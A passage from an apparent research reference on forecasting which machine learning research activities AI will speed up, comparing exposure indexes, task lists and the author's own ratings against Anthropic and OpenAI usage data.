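Computer and information research scientists ranked 191st in the new list, about one standard deviation above the mean. Computer programmers ranked 180th, well below door-to-door sales workers at 36th, which looks odd now that language models write so much code. A likely reason is that none of the ten applications is writing software, and O\*NET classifies programming as a skill, so it isn't among the 52 abilities. The index can only measure coding indirectly, through abilities such as reasoning and comprehension.

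Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Unboxed and Jobs*, built a dynamic version that changes each year as AI improves. They dropped music recognition and collected benchmark results for the other nine applications from 2010 to 2023. They rescaled the results so that steady proportional progress, such as halving the error rate every year, would appear as a straight line. The average slope of an application's benchmarks in a year is its progress $y_{it}$, and an ability's added exposure in year $t$ is

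$$z_{jt} = \sum_{i=1}^{9} y_{it}\, x_{ij}$$

The researchers averaged these gains over each occupation's abilities, reduced the result for occupations that rely on social skills, and added up the yearly results. They took the relatedness scores from an older set based on the judgment of four computer scientists. By 2023, proofreaders were the most exposed occupation, followed by mathematicians.

A forecaster can test the dynamic index by comparing its scores from one year with speed-ups measured later. But like the original, it includes no programming application, and its benchmarks end in 2023, so it doesn't cover the coding agents that researchers use now.

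The two indexes also disagree about work that requires social skills. Engberg and colleagues regressed each index on an occupation's social, cognitive and physical requirements. With the other two requirements held fixed, the most social occupation scored 1.04 standard deviations higher on the AIOE than an occupation requiring no social skills, but 3.10 lower on the dynamic index. A meeting to plan next month's experiments would therefore count as more exposed than solitary analysis under the AIOE and less exposed under the dynamic index. The dynamic index scores social tasks lower largely because its creators assumed that AI would have more trouble replacing them.

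### Scoring research activities by their abilities

All of these versions give one score per occupation, such as 0.968 for computer and information research scientists on the language-modeling index, so they can't rank the activities within machine learning research. Yearly updates don't help, since they change the score for the whole occupation.

One fix is to write a separate ability profile for each activity. O\*NET's questions cover how important an ability is to performance in a person's current job and what level of it the job needs. A rater could answer the same questions about "monitoring a training run" and put the answers into the formula without changing the ability exposures. The table does this with the three abilities and exposures from the earlier example, again using invented weights, and includes a manual job for comparison.

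| Work | Written comprehension | Deductive reasoning | Finger dexterity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 5.15 |
| Monitoring a training run | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5.41 |
| Choosing the next experiment | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 5.33 |
| Laying roof tiles | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.11 |

The three research activities are within 0.26 points of each other, while roofing is about two points lower. Coding comes last of the three only because it involves more typing. If the rater doesn't count typing and removes finger dexterity from all three, coding moves ahead of choosing the next experiment, so the ranking of the three isn't very reliable.

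The scores bunch together because they are averages. If $w_{ja}$ is ability $j$'s share of the total weight in activity $a$, then the gap between activities $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{score}_a - \text{score}_b = \sum_j (w_{ja} - w_{jb})\,A_j$$

Moving a tenth of the weight from an ability with an exposure of 5 to one with an exposure of 6 raises the score by only 0.1. A large gap between scores requires shifting a lot of weight between abilities with very different exposures, which in practice mostly means between mental and physical ones. In the regression by Engberg and colleagues, the social, cognitive and physical requirements together explained about 93% of the variation in the AIOE across occupations, and the physical requirement had by far the largest coefficient. Desk-based research activities all need very little physical ability, so physical requirements add almost no variation to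 their scores.

A rater could borrow profiles from occupations that specialize in similar work instead of inventing them. On the language-modeling index, technical writers score 1.32, statisticians 1.24, computer programmers 1.03, and network and computer systems administrators 0.48. If these occupations stand in for writing papers, analyzing results, writing code and keeping a computing cluster running, the index predicts that AI will help most with papers and least with the cluster. This method uses real data, and the gap for cluster work isn't trivial. But administrators may score lower because they also handle equipment, which a researcher restarting a failed job from a laptop doesn't do.

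Both forms of the repair rest on strong assumptions. One is that an ability is equally exposed to AI wherever people use it, so the deductive reasoning needed to trace a crash to a line of code would be as exposed as the reasoning needed to decide whether a surprising result deserves another month of work. Another is that strengths can make up for weaknesses, since the formula averages over abilities. But an agent that is excellent at nine of the ten abilities a task requires, and hopeless at the tenth, may not be able to do the task at all.

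The formula also ignores overall difficulty, which presumably accounts for much of the difference between research activities. Level enters only as a weight, so if one activity needs every ability at twice the level of another, the factor of two cancels and both get the same score. A student exercise and a frontier research problem would count as equally exposed if they drew on the same abilities in the same proportions.

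### Matching tasks to patents

Webb (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured exposure by extracting verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents and looking for the same pairs in O\*NET's task statements. A task scores high if its pairs are common among the patents, and an occupation's score combines those of its tasks. Because the method scores individual tasks, a rater can apply it to research activities without writing ability profiles.

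Monitoring a training run would probably score high, because detecting faults in machine data is a natural subject for a patent. Choosing a research question would probably score low, since few inventors patent a method for it. Coding's score is harder to guess and might depend on whether the task list says "write code" or "generate programs". This order differs from the most natural reading of the Eloundou labels, in which coding ranks at least as high as monitoring.

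Machine learning research also poses a special problem for patent matching because its task descriptions are full of phrases such as "train a neural network" and "classify images", which are what AI patents are about. The overlap would be large even if no patent saved a researcher any time, because AI is what the researcher is making. A match with a patent on classifying images suggests a tool that could do part of a radiologist's job, but the same match may only describe the product a machine learning researcher is building.

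More recent studies compare the meaning of whole passages, so they don't depend on exact words, but this confusion between tool and product remains. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* uses language-processing methods to measure the exposure of individual tasks from 2010 to 2023, and finds that demand for labor later fell in the more exposed tasks. This is some evidence that text-based scores can detect real effects, although a fall in labor demand does not measure time saved.

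Engberg and colleagues found almost no correlation between Webb's patent-based scores and the ability-based AIOE (0.03 across 771 occupations, not statistically significant). Both are called "AI exposure", so anyone who tests whether exposure predicts speed-up has to say which measure they used.

### Suitability for machine learning

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, started from the properties that make a task learnable. They proposed eight criteria for a suitable task:

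- It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
- Large digital data sets of examples exist, or people can create them.
- It provides clear feedback, and people can define its goals and metrics.
- It doesn't need long chains of reasoning based on varied background knowledge or common sense.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of each decision.
- Some errors are tolerable.
- The pattern to be learned doesn't change quickly.
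- It needs no special dexterity or mobility.

*What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) turned a longer version of this list into 23 statements. Crowd workers used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed with each statement for each of O\*NET's 2,069 detailed work activities. Ten people scored each activity, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The researchers then applied the scores to tasks and averaged them for each occupation.

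The scores' standard deviation was 0.31 across tasks but only 0.11 across occupations. With about 20 tasks per occupation, assigning tasks to occupations at random would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.07 across occupations, so the actual occupations differed only a little more than chance would predict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks, and that firms would have to reorganize jobs to get the full benefit. This is a good reason to rate tasks separately when studying a single occupation.

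Raters of research activities shouldn't just average the 23 answers, however. The dexterity criterion hardly distinguishes between desk-based activities. The criterion about long chains of reasoning described the systems of 2017 but is out of date, because agents now complete many tasks that would take a person several hours. The data criterion made sense when developers trained a separate system for each task, but researchers today use general models that have already learned from a great deal of code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected the rubric to need updating as the technology changed.

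The criterion about goals, feedback and metrics has held up much better. Making training code run faster without changing its output scores well because the goal is clear, a test takes minutes, and the result is a number. Monitoring is a mixed case, since a crash is obvious at once but a subtle fault may not show up for weeks. Choosing a research question scores poorly because people may disagree for years about whether the choice was good. Writing a paper also scores fairly low, even though editing text and writing code are both among the Eloundou rubric's examples of E1, so it is a useful case for telling the two ratings apart.

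Brynjolfsson and Mitchell applied the same reasoning to creative work. They expected machines to take over some creative tasks where people can specify the final goal and software can evaluate the solutions, citing a heat exchanger designed by a program. They also expected people who ask the right questions, including scientists, to become more important. In machine learning research, this suggests that AI will do more to speed up the search for a training recipe that improves a given measure than to speed up choosing the measure.

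### Why feedback might govern speed-up

Clear feedback helps both when a model is trained and when it is used. During training, developers can have the model attempt a task many times and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check, which should make it better at similar tasks. Later, when a researcher delegates such a task, the agent can test its own work and try again, so the researcher has less to check.

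The second effect follows from the speed-up formula given earlier, $S = T/(c + (1-p)T)$. Suppose two coding tasks require the same abilities and would each take a researcher three hours. An agent succeeds on half of its first attempts at each task, and when it fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. The first task has no automatic test, so writing the request and checking the code take an hour, and the speed-up is 1.2x. The second has a reliable test that cuts this time to 15 minutes, which raises the speed-up to 1.7x even though the agent's success rate is the same.

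If the agent can also use the test to make up to three independent attempts, its chance of success rises to $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$ and the speed-up to 4.8x, ignoring the time the agent takes. The true gain would be smaller because real attempts are seldom independent: an agent that misunderstood the request once will probably misunderstand it again. Even so, the AIOE formula would give both tasks the same score, while a rating of feedback would distinguish them.

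However, a result can be easy to measure and still be wrong, as when test examples leak into the training data, and fixing the leak would not help an agent that only tries to raise accuracy. Raters should therefore ask whether the metric captures what the researcher wants, which takes more knowledge of the work than most crowd workers have. Tasks with clear metrics are also the most likely to have been automated already with ordinary software, such as programs that search for good training settings, so a language model may add little. The 2018 scores also cover only technical feasibility, not the cost of adopting a tool or whether anyone wants to use it.

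Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that automating the most measurable tasks first leaves people with work that is harder to evaluate. If that happens in machine learning research, speed-ups will be hardest to measure in the activities that AI speeds up least.

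## Choosing a task list and writing down the predictions

To compare these ratings with measured speed-ups, a forecaster needs a list of the tasks machine learning researchers do. Economists usually start from O\*NET, so its entry for the closest occupation is the natural first place to look.

### O\*NET's tasks for research scientists

O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists* lists 15 task statements for an occupation that employed about 40,300 people in 2024. The statements have to fit jobs as different as control system computer scientist and scientific programmer analyst, so some are broad. "Design computers and the software that runs them" covers both laying out a processor and writing an operating system. "Evaluate project plans and proposals to assess feasibility issues" could mean checking for ten minutes whether an experiment fits on the available machines or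 reviewing the plan for a huge training run for a month.

A third statement begins "Maintain network hardware and software, direct network security measures, and monitor networks". It contains at least four different jobs, and the Eloundou rubric would not treat them alike:

| Part of the statement | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a failed network card | E0 | Someone has to do it by hand |
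| Writing a script that changes settings on many machines | E1 | The rubric lists writing code to instructions |
| Watching the network for faults | E2 | The model needs software that feeds it the logs |
| Deciding which staff may use which machines | E0, arguably | Most of the time goes into consulting people |

A rater who had to choose one label for the whole statement might settle on E2, which fits only one of the four parts.

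The list also leaves out much of machine learning research. No statement mentions training a model, running an experiment, reading the literature or writing a paper. None mentions programming, although the page lists it among the occupation's skills and general work activities. O\*NET lists PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks, only in the software section, under database query tools. At least five of the 15 statements are clearly about management, such as adjusting budgets and taking part in staffing decisions. If all the statements counted equally, those five would make up a third of the occupation's exposure score, although a researcher with no staff may do none of them.

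O\*NET has gaps in other occupations too. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that built task lists for six occupations from interviews with 132 workers. The researchers found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET, and say that a fuller list can change an occupation's estimated exposure. But TaskNet matched only 75% of the tasks that O\*NET lists, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). Some of the unmatched tasks may be work that few people still do, but with an average of 22 interviews per occupation, others were probably missed because nobody mentioned them.

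### Interviews with eight researchers

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, got a more specific list by asking researchers directly. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work and what AI might take over in the next five years. Four of them had worked on large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source models. They described six broad areas of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen divided the first four areas into eight activities and sorted them by how easily AI might automate them:

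- **Easier:** writing the first working version of an experiment, debugging, and monitoring training runs.
- **Unclear:** planning experiments in detail, improving the performance of an existing system, and organizing training across many machines.
- **Harder:** high-level planning and analyzing results.

The sorting reflects several considerations. Debugging looked easier partly because a researcher can verify the fix, so the AI doesn't have to be as reliable. Monitoring is often repetitive. High-level planning needs novel ideas and deep reasoning. It takes little dedicated time, but a bad choice of topic can ruin the whole project.

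All eight participants expected automation to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analyzing results. They disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected that within five years agents would carry out whole experiments from a written description, while another considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. One doubted that handing over the coding would help much, because writing the code is how researchers notice the decisions involved and learn what to suspect when something breaks. If that's right, faster coding could slow the later analysis, and timing only the coding would miss that slowdown.

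Eight people is a small sample, and some activities have even less evidence behind them. Only two participants described organizing and monitoring runs as separate kinds of work, and those with small experiments barely mentioned running them. But Owen published the results in August 2024, before the current coding agents existed, so later evidence can test the sorting as a prediction.

### Epoch AI's task list

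Epoch AI's June 2026 list is much more detailed, with more than sixty tasks under six headings. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled it from earlier literature and brainstorming, and it includes descriptions and concrete examples. Each heading has its own inputs and outputs. For "run", the input might be a benchmark with all its supporting software, and the output might be a set of final results.

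The headings have subheadings, which contain the individual tasks. "Run" has three: monitoring runs, maintaining the hardware, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. The monitoring tasks involve watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting a run back on track. These are much easier to rate than O\*NET's statement about networks.

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, so replacing a network card and writing a configuration script would be separate tasks. They also made finer distinctions where the work takes "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a recipe for the later stages of training, because people seem to disagree about how AI will affect such decisions. They considered arranging the list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code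 would have appeared under several stages, and others would have fitted none.

This rule is sensible for rating tasks, but it can distort a count of them. Epoch AI suggests tracking over time the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI has automated one of them, or 10%. If someone then splits that task into five, AI has automated five of 14 tasks, or 36%, without having improved. Weighting each task by the working time it takes would avoid the jump, but someone would have to measure that time.

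The three researchers call the list a first attempt and ask readers to report tasks they missed or described badly. They also warn that a list based on human work could miss important tasks if future AI makes progress in other ways. For example, researchers write memos to summarize their findings, but AI systems might share theirs differently. Epoch AI notes that the newsletter in which the post appeared gives its authors' views, not necessarily the organization's. Even so, OpenAI has since used the list's six headings to sort its own agents' output.

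### Automation levels and exposure labels

Epoch AI's list also gives each task an automation level from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing, with no real change to how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
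| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Completes the task with little or no human involvement |

Denain, Kwon and Ho assigned the levels themselves, based on how much they think current AI automates each task, and call the approach quite subjective. Employees of an AI company might well give different answers, since they can see tools and working habits that outsiders can't.

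The Eloundou labels measure how much time AI could save, while automation levels measure how much of the work it does now. An E1 task can be at level 0 because nobody has tried using AI for it. The two measures can also disagree once people do use AI. Suppose the experiment code would take a researcher three hours alone. If the researcher leads the work and reviews everything, but AI suggestions cut the time to one hour, the automation level is 2 and the speed-up is 3x. If an agent writes nearly all the code from a short request, but the researcher needs two hours to check and correct it, the level is 4 but the speed-up is only 1.5x, which fails the Eloundou test.

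For the same reason, the table of predictions below has no column for Epoch AI's levels. They describe what AI was already doing in June 2026, so they are closer to evidence than to a forecast.

### Ratings for ten activities

The table covers ten research activities, a compromise between O\*NET's vague statements and a list of sixty tasks, which few experiments could test individually. The activities span all six of Epoch AI's headings. "Inference and serving code" means the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. A few of the activities would fail Epoch AI's splitting rule. For example, "analyzing results" includes both plotting a curve and deciding whether it refutes a hypothesis.

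The Eloundou, ability and feedback ratings are this reference's own coding, not published scores for these activities. A question mark means a careful rater could have chosen differently. The last column shows how Owen sorted the closest matching activity.

| Activity | Eloundou label | Ability score | Feedback | 2024 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | E2 | 1.32 ? | Medium | Not sorted |
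| Choosing directions | E0 ? | 0.97 | Low | Harder |
| Designing experiments | E1 ? | 0.97 | Low ? | Unclear |
| Writing experiment code | E1 | 1.03 | Medium ? | Easier |
| Writing inference and serving code | E2 ? | 1.03 | High ? | Unclear |
| Troubleshooting infrastructure | E2 | 0.48 ? | High | Unclear ? |
| Monitoring runs | E2 | 0.48 ? | Medium | Easier |
| Optimizing a training script | E2 ? | 1.03 | High | Unclear |
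| Analyzing results | E2 ? | 1.24 | Low | Harder |
| Writing up | E1 | 1.32 | Low | Not sorted |

The coding is not blind, because OpenAI had already published success rates for monitoring and for serving code, and anyone who knows them may lean toward labels that fit. As a partial safeguard, the labels follow the Eloundou rubric of August 2023, including its limit of 2,000 words of context, and the feedback ratings use a criterion from 2017. A better test would use several raters who know the work but haven't seen the results.

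**Eloundou labels.** The reasons for these are:

- *Reading papers* is E2 because most papers exceed 2,000 words and new ones appear after the model's training. Software has to find them and pass them to the model in pieces.
- *Choosing directions* is E0 because much of the time goes into discussion with colleagues and into weighing evidence that isn't written down. The rubric's worked example about applying "theoretical expertise and innovation" points toward E1, so this label is very uncertain.
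- *Designing experiments* is E1 because that worked example fits it better. Principles such as changing one thing at a time are well known, and the question usually fits in a prompt. A rater who followed the skill regression, with its negative coefficients on science and critical thinking, might choose E0.
- *Writing experiment code* is E1 if the script is self-contained, since the rubric lists writing code to instructions.
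- *Writing inference and serving code* is E2 because a change usually depends on many other files in a large system. A rater who considered all coding alike would make it E1.
- *Troubleshooting infrastructure* is E2 because the cause of a fault is usually somewhere in the logs and settings of machines that a chat model can't see.
- *Monitoring runs* is E2 because the model needs software to send it the logs every few minutes.
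- *Optimizing a training script* is E2 because a model can suggest faster code, but someone still has to run each version and time it. If the slow part is obvious from reading the script, E1 is the better label.
- *Analyzing results* is E2 because software could let the model calculate and plot from files too large for a prompt. If most of the time goes into deciding what the results mean, E0 may be right.
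- *Writing up* is E1 because the rubric's examples include editing text, and a researcher can work on one section at a time.

The ability-score column uses occupations' scores from the language-modeling index of Felten, Raj and Seamans. Separate ability profiles for the ten activities would produce almost identical scores, because none of the 19 abilities O\*NET lists for research scientists involves strength or manual dexterity.

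Writing up gets the score of technical writers because their job is to explain technical material in prose. Reading papers gets the same score because technical writers have to understand the material first, though no occupation on the index closely matches a researcher reading the literature. Analyzing results gets the score of statisticians, who are a reasonable match. All three kinds of code get the score of computer programmers, so this rating can't be used to compare them. Choosing directions and designing experiments get the score of research scientists because those activities are the most specific to research.

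The low score for troubleshooting and monitoring comes from network and computer systems administrators, and may partly reflect their work with equipment. Monitoring also depends heavily on what O\*NET calls problem sensitivity, the ability to tell that something is wrong or likely to go wrong, so a profile that emphasized that ability could give a different score.

The feedback column uses only the learnability criterion about goals, feedback and metrics, because the others are out of date or hardly vary between desk-based activities. "High" means software can usually check the result within hours. "Medium" means the check catches only some failures or needs a person, and "low" means people may still disagree about the result months later.

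Optimizing a script is rated high because software can test both its speed and its output. Troubleshooting is rated high because it is easy to see whether the failed job runs again, although an intermittent fault can seem fixed when it isn't. Serving code can also be tested for speed and correct output, but some problems appear only under real traffic, so its rating is doubtful. Experiment code is rated medium because a crash is obvious but a leak of test examples into the training data is not. A laboratory with very good automatic tests could reasonably rate it high.

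Monitoring is medium because subtle faults are much harder to notice than crashes. Reading is medium too, because a person can check a summary of a paper against the original, but it is harder to know whether the search missed a more important paper. The other four activities are low. There is no known right answer to check against for a research direction, for what a surprising result means or for whether a paper explains it well. Designing experiments is closer to medium, because a reviewer can spot a missing comparison before the experiment starts, but it is usually clear only afterwards whether the design teaches anyone much.

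In the 2024 interviews, Owen's category for improving an existing system includes making it more efficient and preparing it for large-scale use. It therefore covers optimizing a script and is the nearest match for serving code. Troubleshooting matches Owen's category for organizing distributed training, which includes investigating network and hardware problems. But Owen listed debugging, and detecting problems in a computing cluster, among the easier activities, so troubleshooting could arguably go with those instead. Reading and writing up have no rating because Owen sorted only the activities in the experimental loop.

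### What the ratings predict

The Eloundou labels predict the size of the speed-ups as well as their order. Designing experiments, writing experiment code and writing up should each go at least twice as fast with a chat model alone. The six E2 activities should also reach 2x once the right software exists. Today's coding agents already include much of that software. If it is good enough, the labels imply a speed-up of at least 2x for nine of the ten activities, all except choosing directions. A timed experiment that used capable agents and found a 1.2x speed-up for writing experiment code would be clear evidence against this prediction.

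The E1 activities should still rank first under beta, which gives E2 half credit. The ten activities have an average beta of 0.6 when weighted equally. Changing only the doubtful labels could move that average to anywhere from 0.45 to 0.80, so it is weak evidence about machine learning research as a whole.

The ability scores and the feedback ratings predict only the order of the speedups, not their size, and the two orders are very different. The ability scores put reading and writing up first, followed closely by analysis, with troubleshooting and monitoring well behind. The gap between coding (1.03) and choosing directions (0.97) is too small to rank one above the other with confidence. The feedback ratings put optimizing scripts, serving code and troubleshooting at the top, and choosing directions, design, analysis and writing up at the bottom.

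The ten activities form 45 pairs. In 20 of those pairs, neither the Eloundou labels under beta nor the feedback ratings give a tie, and the two ratings disagree on the order in 13 of the 20. Measurements should therefore be able to favor one rating over the other. But much of the disagreement depends on one doubtful label. If designing experiments is labeled E0 instead of E1, the two ratings disagree on only 8 of 21 untied pairs.

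An activity is much more useful for the test when the measures lead to different predictions for it. Writing up is E1 and has the joint highest ability score but poor feedback, so a large speed-up there would count against the feedback rating. Troubleshooting has the joint lowest ability score but good feedback. Monitoring also has the joint lowest ability score, but it was among the easier activities in Owen's interviews. Choosing directions is less useful because it is at or near the bottom in the Eloundou labels, the feedback ratings and the interviews, so a small speed-up there would fit all three.

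In a review of past research, Owen reports that earlier ratings of this kind, based on task features and matches with patents, explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages during previous waves of automation. But hiring and wages depend on many things besides how fast people work, so the speed-up of a single task might follow the ratings more closely.

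## Testing the ratings against records of AI use

AI companies have records of what millions of people ask their systems to do, and some have sorted the requests by task and published the totals. If the ratings are accurate, people should use AI most for the tasks with the highest scores. The records can't show whether AI makes a task go twice as fast, but they cover far more work than anyone could time. A rating that couldn't even predict where people use AI would be hard to trust.

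### From conversations to observed exposure

Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude in a series of reports called the Economic Index. For the September 2025 release, which covered about a week in August, the company assigned each query by content to one of 17,659 O\*NET tasks. Claude also labeled each query with one of five patterns of use, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). In three, which count as augmentation, people ask Claude to critique their work, explain something, or refine an idea with them over a conversation. In the other two, which count as automation, Claude does the task alone or with small corrections.

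Requests are matched to O\*NET task statements by content, and the statements for research scientists don't mention programming. A machine learning researcher's request to fix a training script is therefore probably counted under computer programmers or software developers. The usage figures for research scientists would then leave out much of what these researchers do with Claude.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, used these data to build a measure they call observed exposure. It takes four steps:

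1. Discard every task with a beta of 0, which means every task labeled E0 in 2023.
2. Of the remaining tasks, count those with enough work-related use of Claude as covered.
3. Give a covered task full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if Claude only assists.
4. Average over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Claude supplied the time estimates, as Mouchel and colleagues point out.

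Suppose a job has four tasks that take equal time. Claude does the first automatically (1), assists with the second (0.5) and isn't used for the third (0). People use Claude constantly for the fourth, but that task has a beta of 0, so it also counts as 0. The job's observed exposure is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, at 75%. Coverage for computer and mathematical occupations was 33%, although beta implies that language models could speed up 94% of their tasks. Beta could still be right about the other 61%. If people used Claude for every exposed task but only as an assistant, coverage would be 47%, because assistive use gets half weight. People may do some of the tasks with a rival product, or too rarely to reach the threshold. Massenkoff and McCrory also cite legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks. For example, the 2023 raters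 considered authorizing drug refills fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen anyone use Claude for it.

### The match with the Eloundou labels

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared raw usage with beta. Tasks with a beta of 1 accounted for 68% of Claude use, and tasks with a beta of 0 accounted for 3%. The remaining 29% went to tasks with a beta of 0.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*.

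Tasks that the raters had called exposed accounted for 97% of use, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they made up more than half of all tasks. The table compares each class's share of use with its share of O\*NET tasks, using GPT-4's labels from 2023.

| Beta | Share of Claude use | Share of all tasks | Use divided by tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 14% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 41% | 0.7 |
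| 0 | 3% | 45% | 0.07 |

For exposed tasks as a whole, the ratio is only 97/55, or about 1.8. Under the human labels, roughly 15%, 32% and 53% of tasks fall into the three classes, and the ratios are similar at 4.5, 0.9 and 0.06.

The biggest contrast by far is between exposed and unexposed work. The average task with a beta of 1 gets about 70 times as much use as the average task with a beta of 0. Simply sorting O\*NET tasks into desk work and physical work would produce much of that contrast, because people seldom use chatbots for physical work. Machine learning research is almost entirely on the exposed side, as are nine of the ten activities rated earlier.

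The useful comparison for research is therefore between tasks with a beta of 1 and tasks with a beta of 0.5. The average task with a beta of 1 gets about seven times as much AI use as the average task with a beta of 0.5, or five times as much using the human labels. This difference is in the direction beta predicts and is the best evidence for the ratings in these data.

It's still weaker than a factor of seven suggests. O\*NET counts each task once, however many people do it, and Claude is especially popular for coding. Suppose coding tasks, all with a beta of 1, made up 40% of use (an invented figure). Excluding them would leave tasks with a beta of 1 at 47% of use and reduce the factor from seven to just under three. A single popular activity could therefore explain more than half of the difference.

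Low AI use on E2 tasks is also roughly what the label implies, since raters chose E2 for tasks that needed software beyond a chat interface. It is weak evidence of how much time people would save with that software. Many machine learning researchers now have coding agents, which are software of this kind, so the factor of seven may not apply to their work at all.

### Scores that already contain the ratings

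The comparison above uses raw usage, and the 2023 labels did not influence which tasks people brought to Claude. Observed exposure, by contrast, starts by removing every task with a beta of 0. If a new model made choosing research directions twice as fast and every researcher used it for that, an E0 label would still keep the activity's score at zero. Observed exposure therefore can't identify tasks that the raters wrongly labeled unexposed, and this filter creates some of its correlation with beta.

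*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) classes Anthropic's scores as a "hybrid" measure, for this reason or a similar one, and keeps them out of the main analysis. Yu also warns against reading too much into agreement between the Eloundou scores and the AIOE, because both use O\*NET information. The index from Mouchel and colleagues is fitted to usage data, so its agreement with records of Claude use does not test its labels.

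Usage data seem to contain some information that beta lacks. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the US government's forecast of an occupation's job growth through 2034 was 0.6 points lower. Beta alone did not correlate with the forecasts. The relationship is slight, though, and a job forecast doesn't measure time saved.

A fair test needs to compare raw usage data with exposure ratings that were fixed beforehand. A task list written for research would also help, as would accounting for how long people spend on each task.

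### Scientists' sessions with Claude

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues, comes closer to this. They analyzed 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans from August and September 2026, about 129,000 in the general Claude apps and 78,000 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model label each session and kept only the labels. The model first identified which sessions were scientific research, then assigned each of those to a field and a task in SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks. Althoff and Cristian Alamos had built SciNet with a language model, following the style of O\*NET's task statements. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports an accuracy check on 5,000 synthetic transcripts. The model assigned the right field 83% of the time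 but the right task only 69%, or 64% when the transcript didn't repeat the label's wording. Real sessions are presumably messier. Because about a third of the task labels were wrong, the results for broad categories deserve more trust than those for single tasks.

SciNet also estimates how much time researchers spend on each task, which made it possible to see where AI use was high relative to working time. The table shows four of the eight categories, with figures from 박 and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

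| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideation and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing's share of Claude use is twice its share of working time, while ideation's is only about 0.6 times. Anthropic suggests that scientists may prefer to develop ideas themselves or may think AI is limited at it, but also that the classifier may have labeled some sessions that included ideation as something else. Ideation's share also varies by product. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a version made for researchers, ideation accounted for 8% of sessions, slightly more than its share of working time.

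Tasks with low AI use can still be important. In a survey of 528 scientists, most of them active AI users in the life and health sciences, respondents ranked ideation as the most important task for research results, followed by data gathering.

The researchers then had a language model score how well AI could in theory do each SciNet task, and compared the scores with use. Tasks in the top fifth made up about twice as large a share of Claude use as of working time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code use. The bottom fifth, which contained most of the physical tasks, got almost no use.

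Physical work also inflates this result but doesn't explain all of it. If the bottom fifth of tasks takes a fifth of researchers' time and gets no use, the other tasks' share of use must average 1.25 times their share of time. The top fifth is still at about 1.6 times that average on Claude and 3.2 times on Claude Code. So capability scores seem to predict use among desk-based tasks too, which the 97% figure can't show.

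However, language models produced the task list, the time estimates, the capability scores and the session labels. If they all tend to associate AI with certain tasks, such as drafting a manuscript, they could rate those tasks as highly feasible and also assign too many sessions to them. That would create a correlation even if capability had no effect on use. When Anthropic kept only the sessions that the classifier labeled with high confidence, the study's correlations changed by at most 0.04. This makes random mislabeling a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias, which can also affect high-confidence labels.

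Computer science has 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 11.9% of research sessions on Claude and 32.7% on Claude Code. AI and machine learning has 1.2% of researchers but accounted for 5.0% and 15.2% of those sessions, about four and 13 times its share of researchers. Any exposure measure would predict heavy use in a field that consists mostly of code and text, but machine learning researchers are also unusually likely to know about these tools and enjoy trying them. These figures also compare whole fields, so they can't be used to rank the activities within machine learning.

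Anthropic also modeled how much AI might accelerate research. Output in computer science and statistics roughly doubled in the scenario with current capabilities and increased up to 15- or 16-fold in the one where AI automated every non-physical step. 박 notes that the researchers present these as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts. They illustrate what the capability scores might imply but aren't evidence that the scores are right.

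### Scientists' messages to ChatGPT

OpenAI studied a smaller group of people but asked some of them about time. Liao and colleagues analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including computer science. The scientists had enrolled in a program that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT, and their messages included work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An automatic classifier sorted the messages by research activity, and nobody read the messages to check the results.

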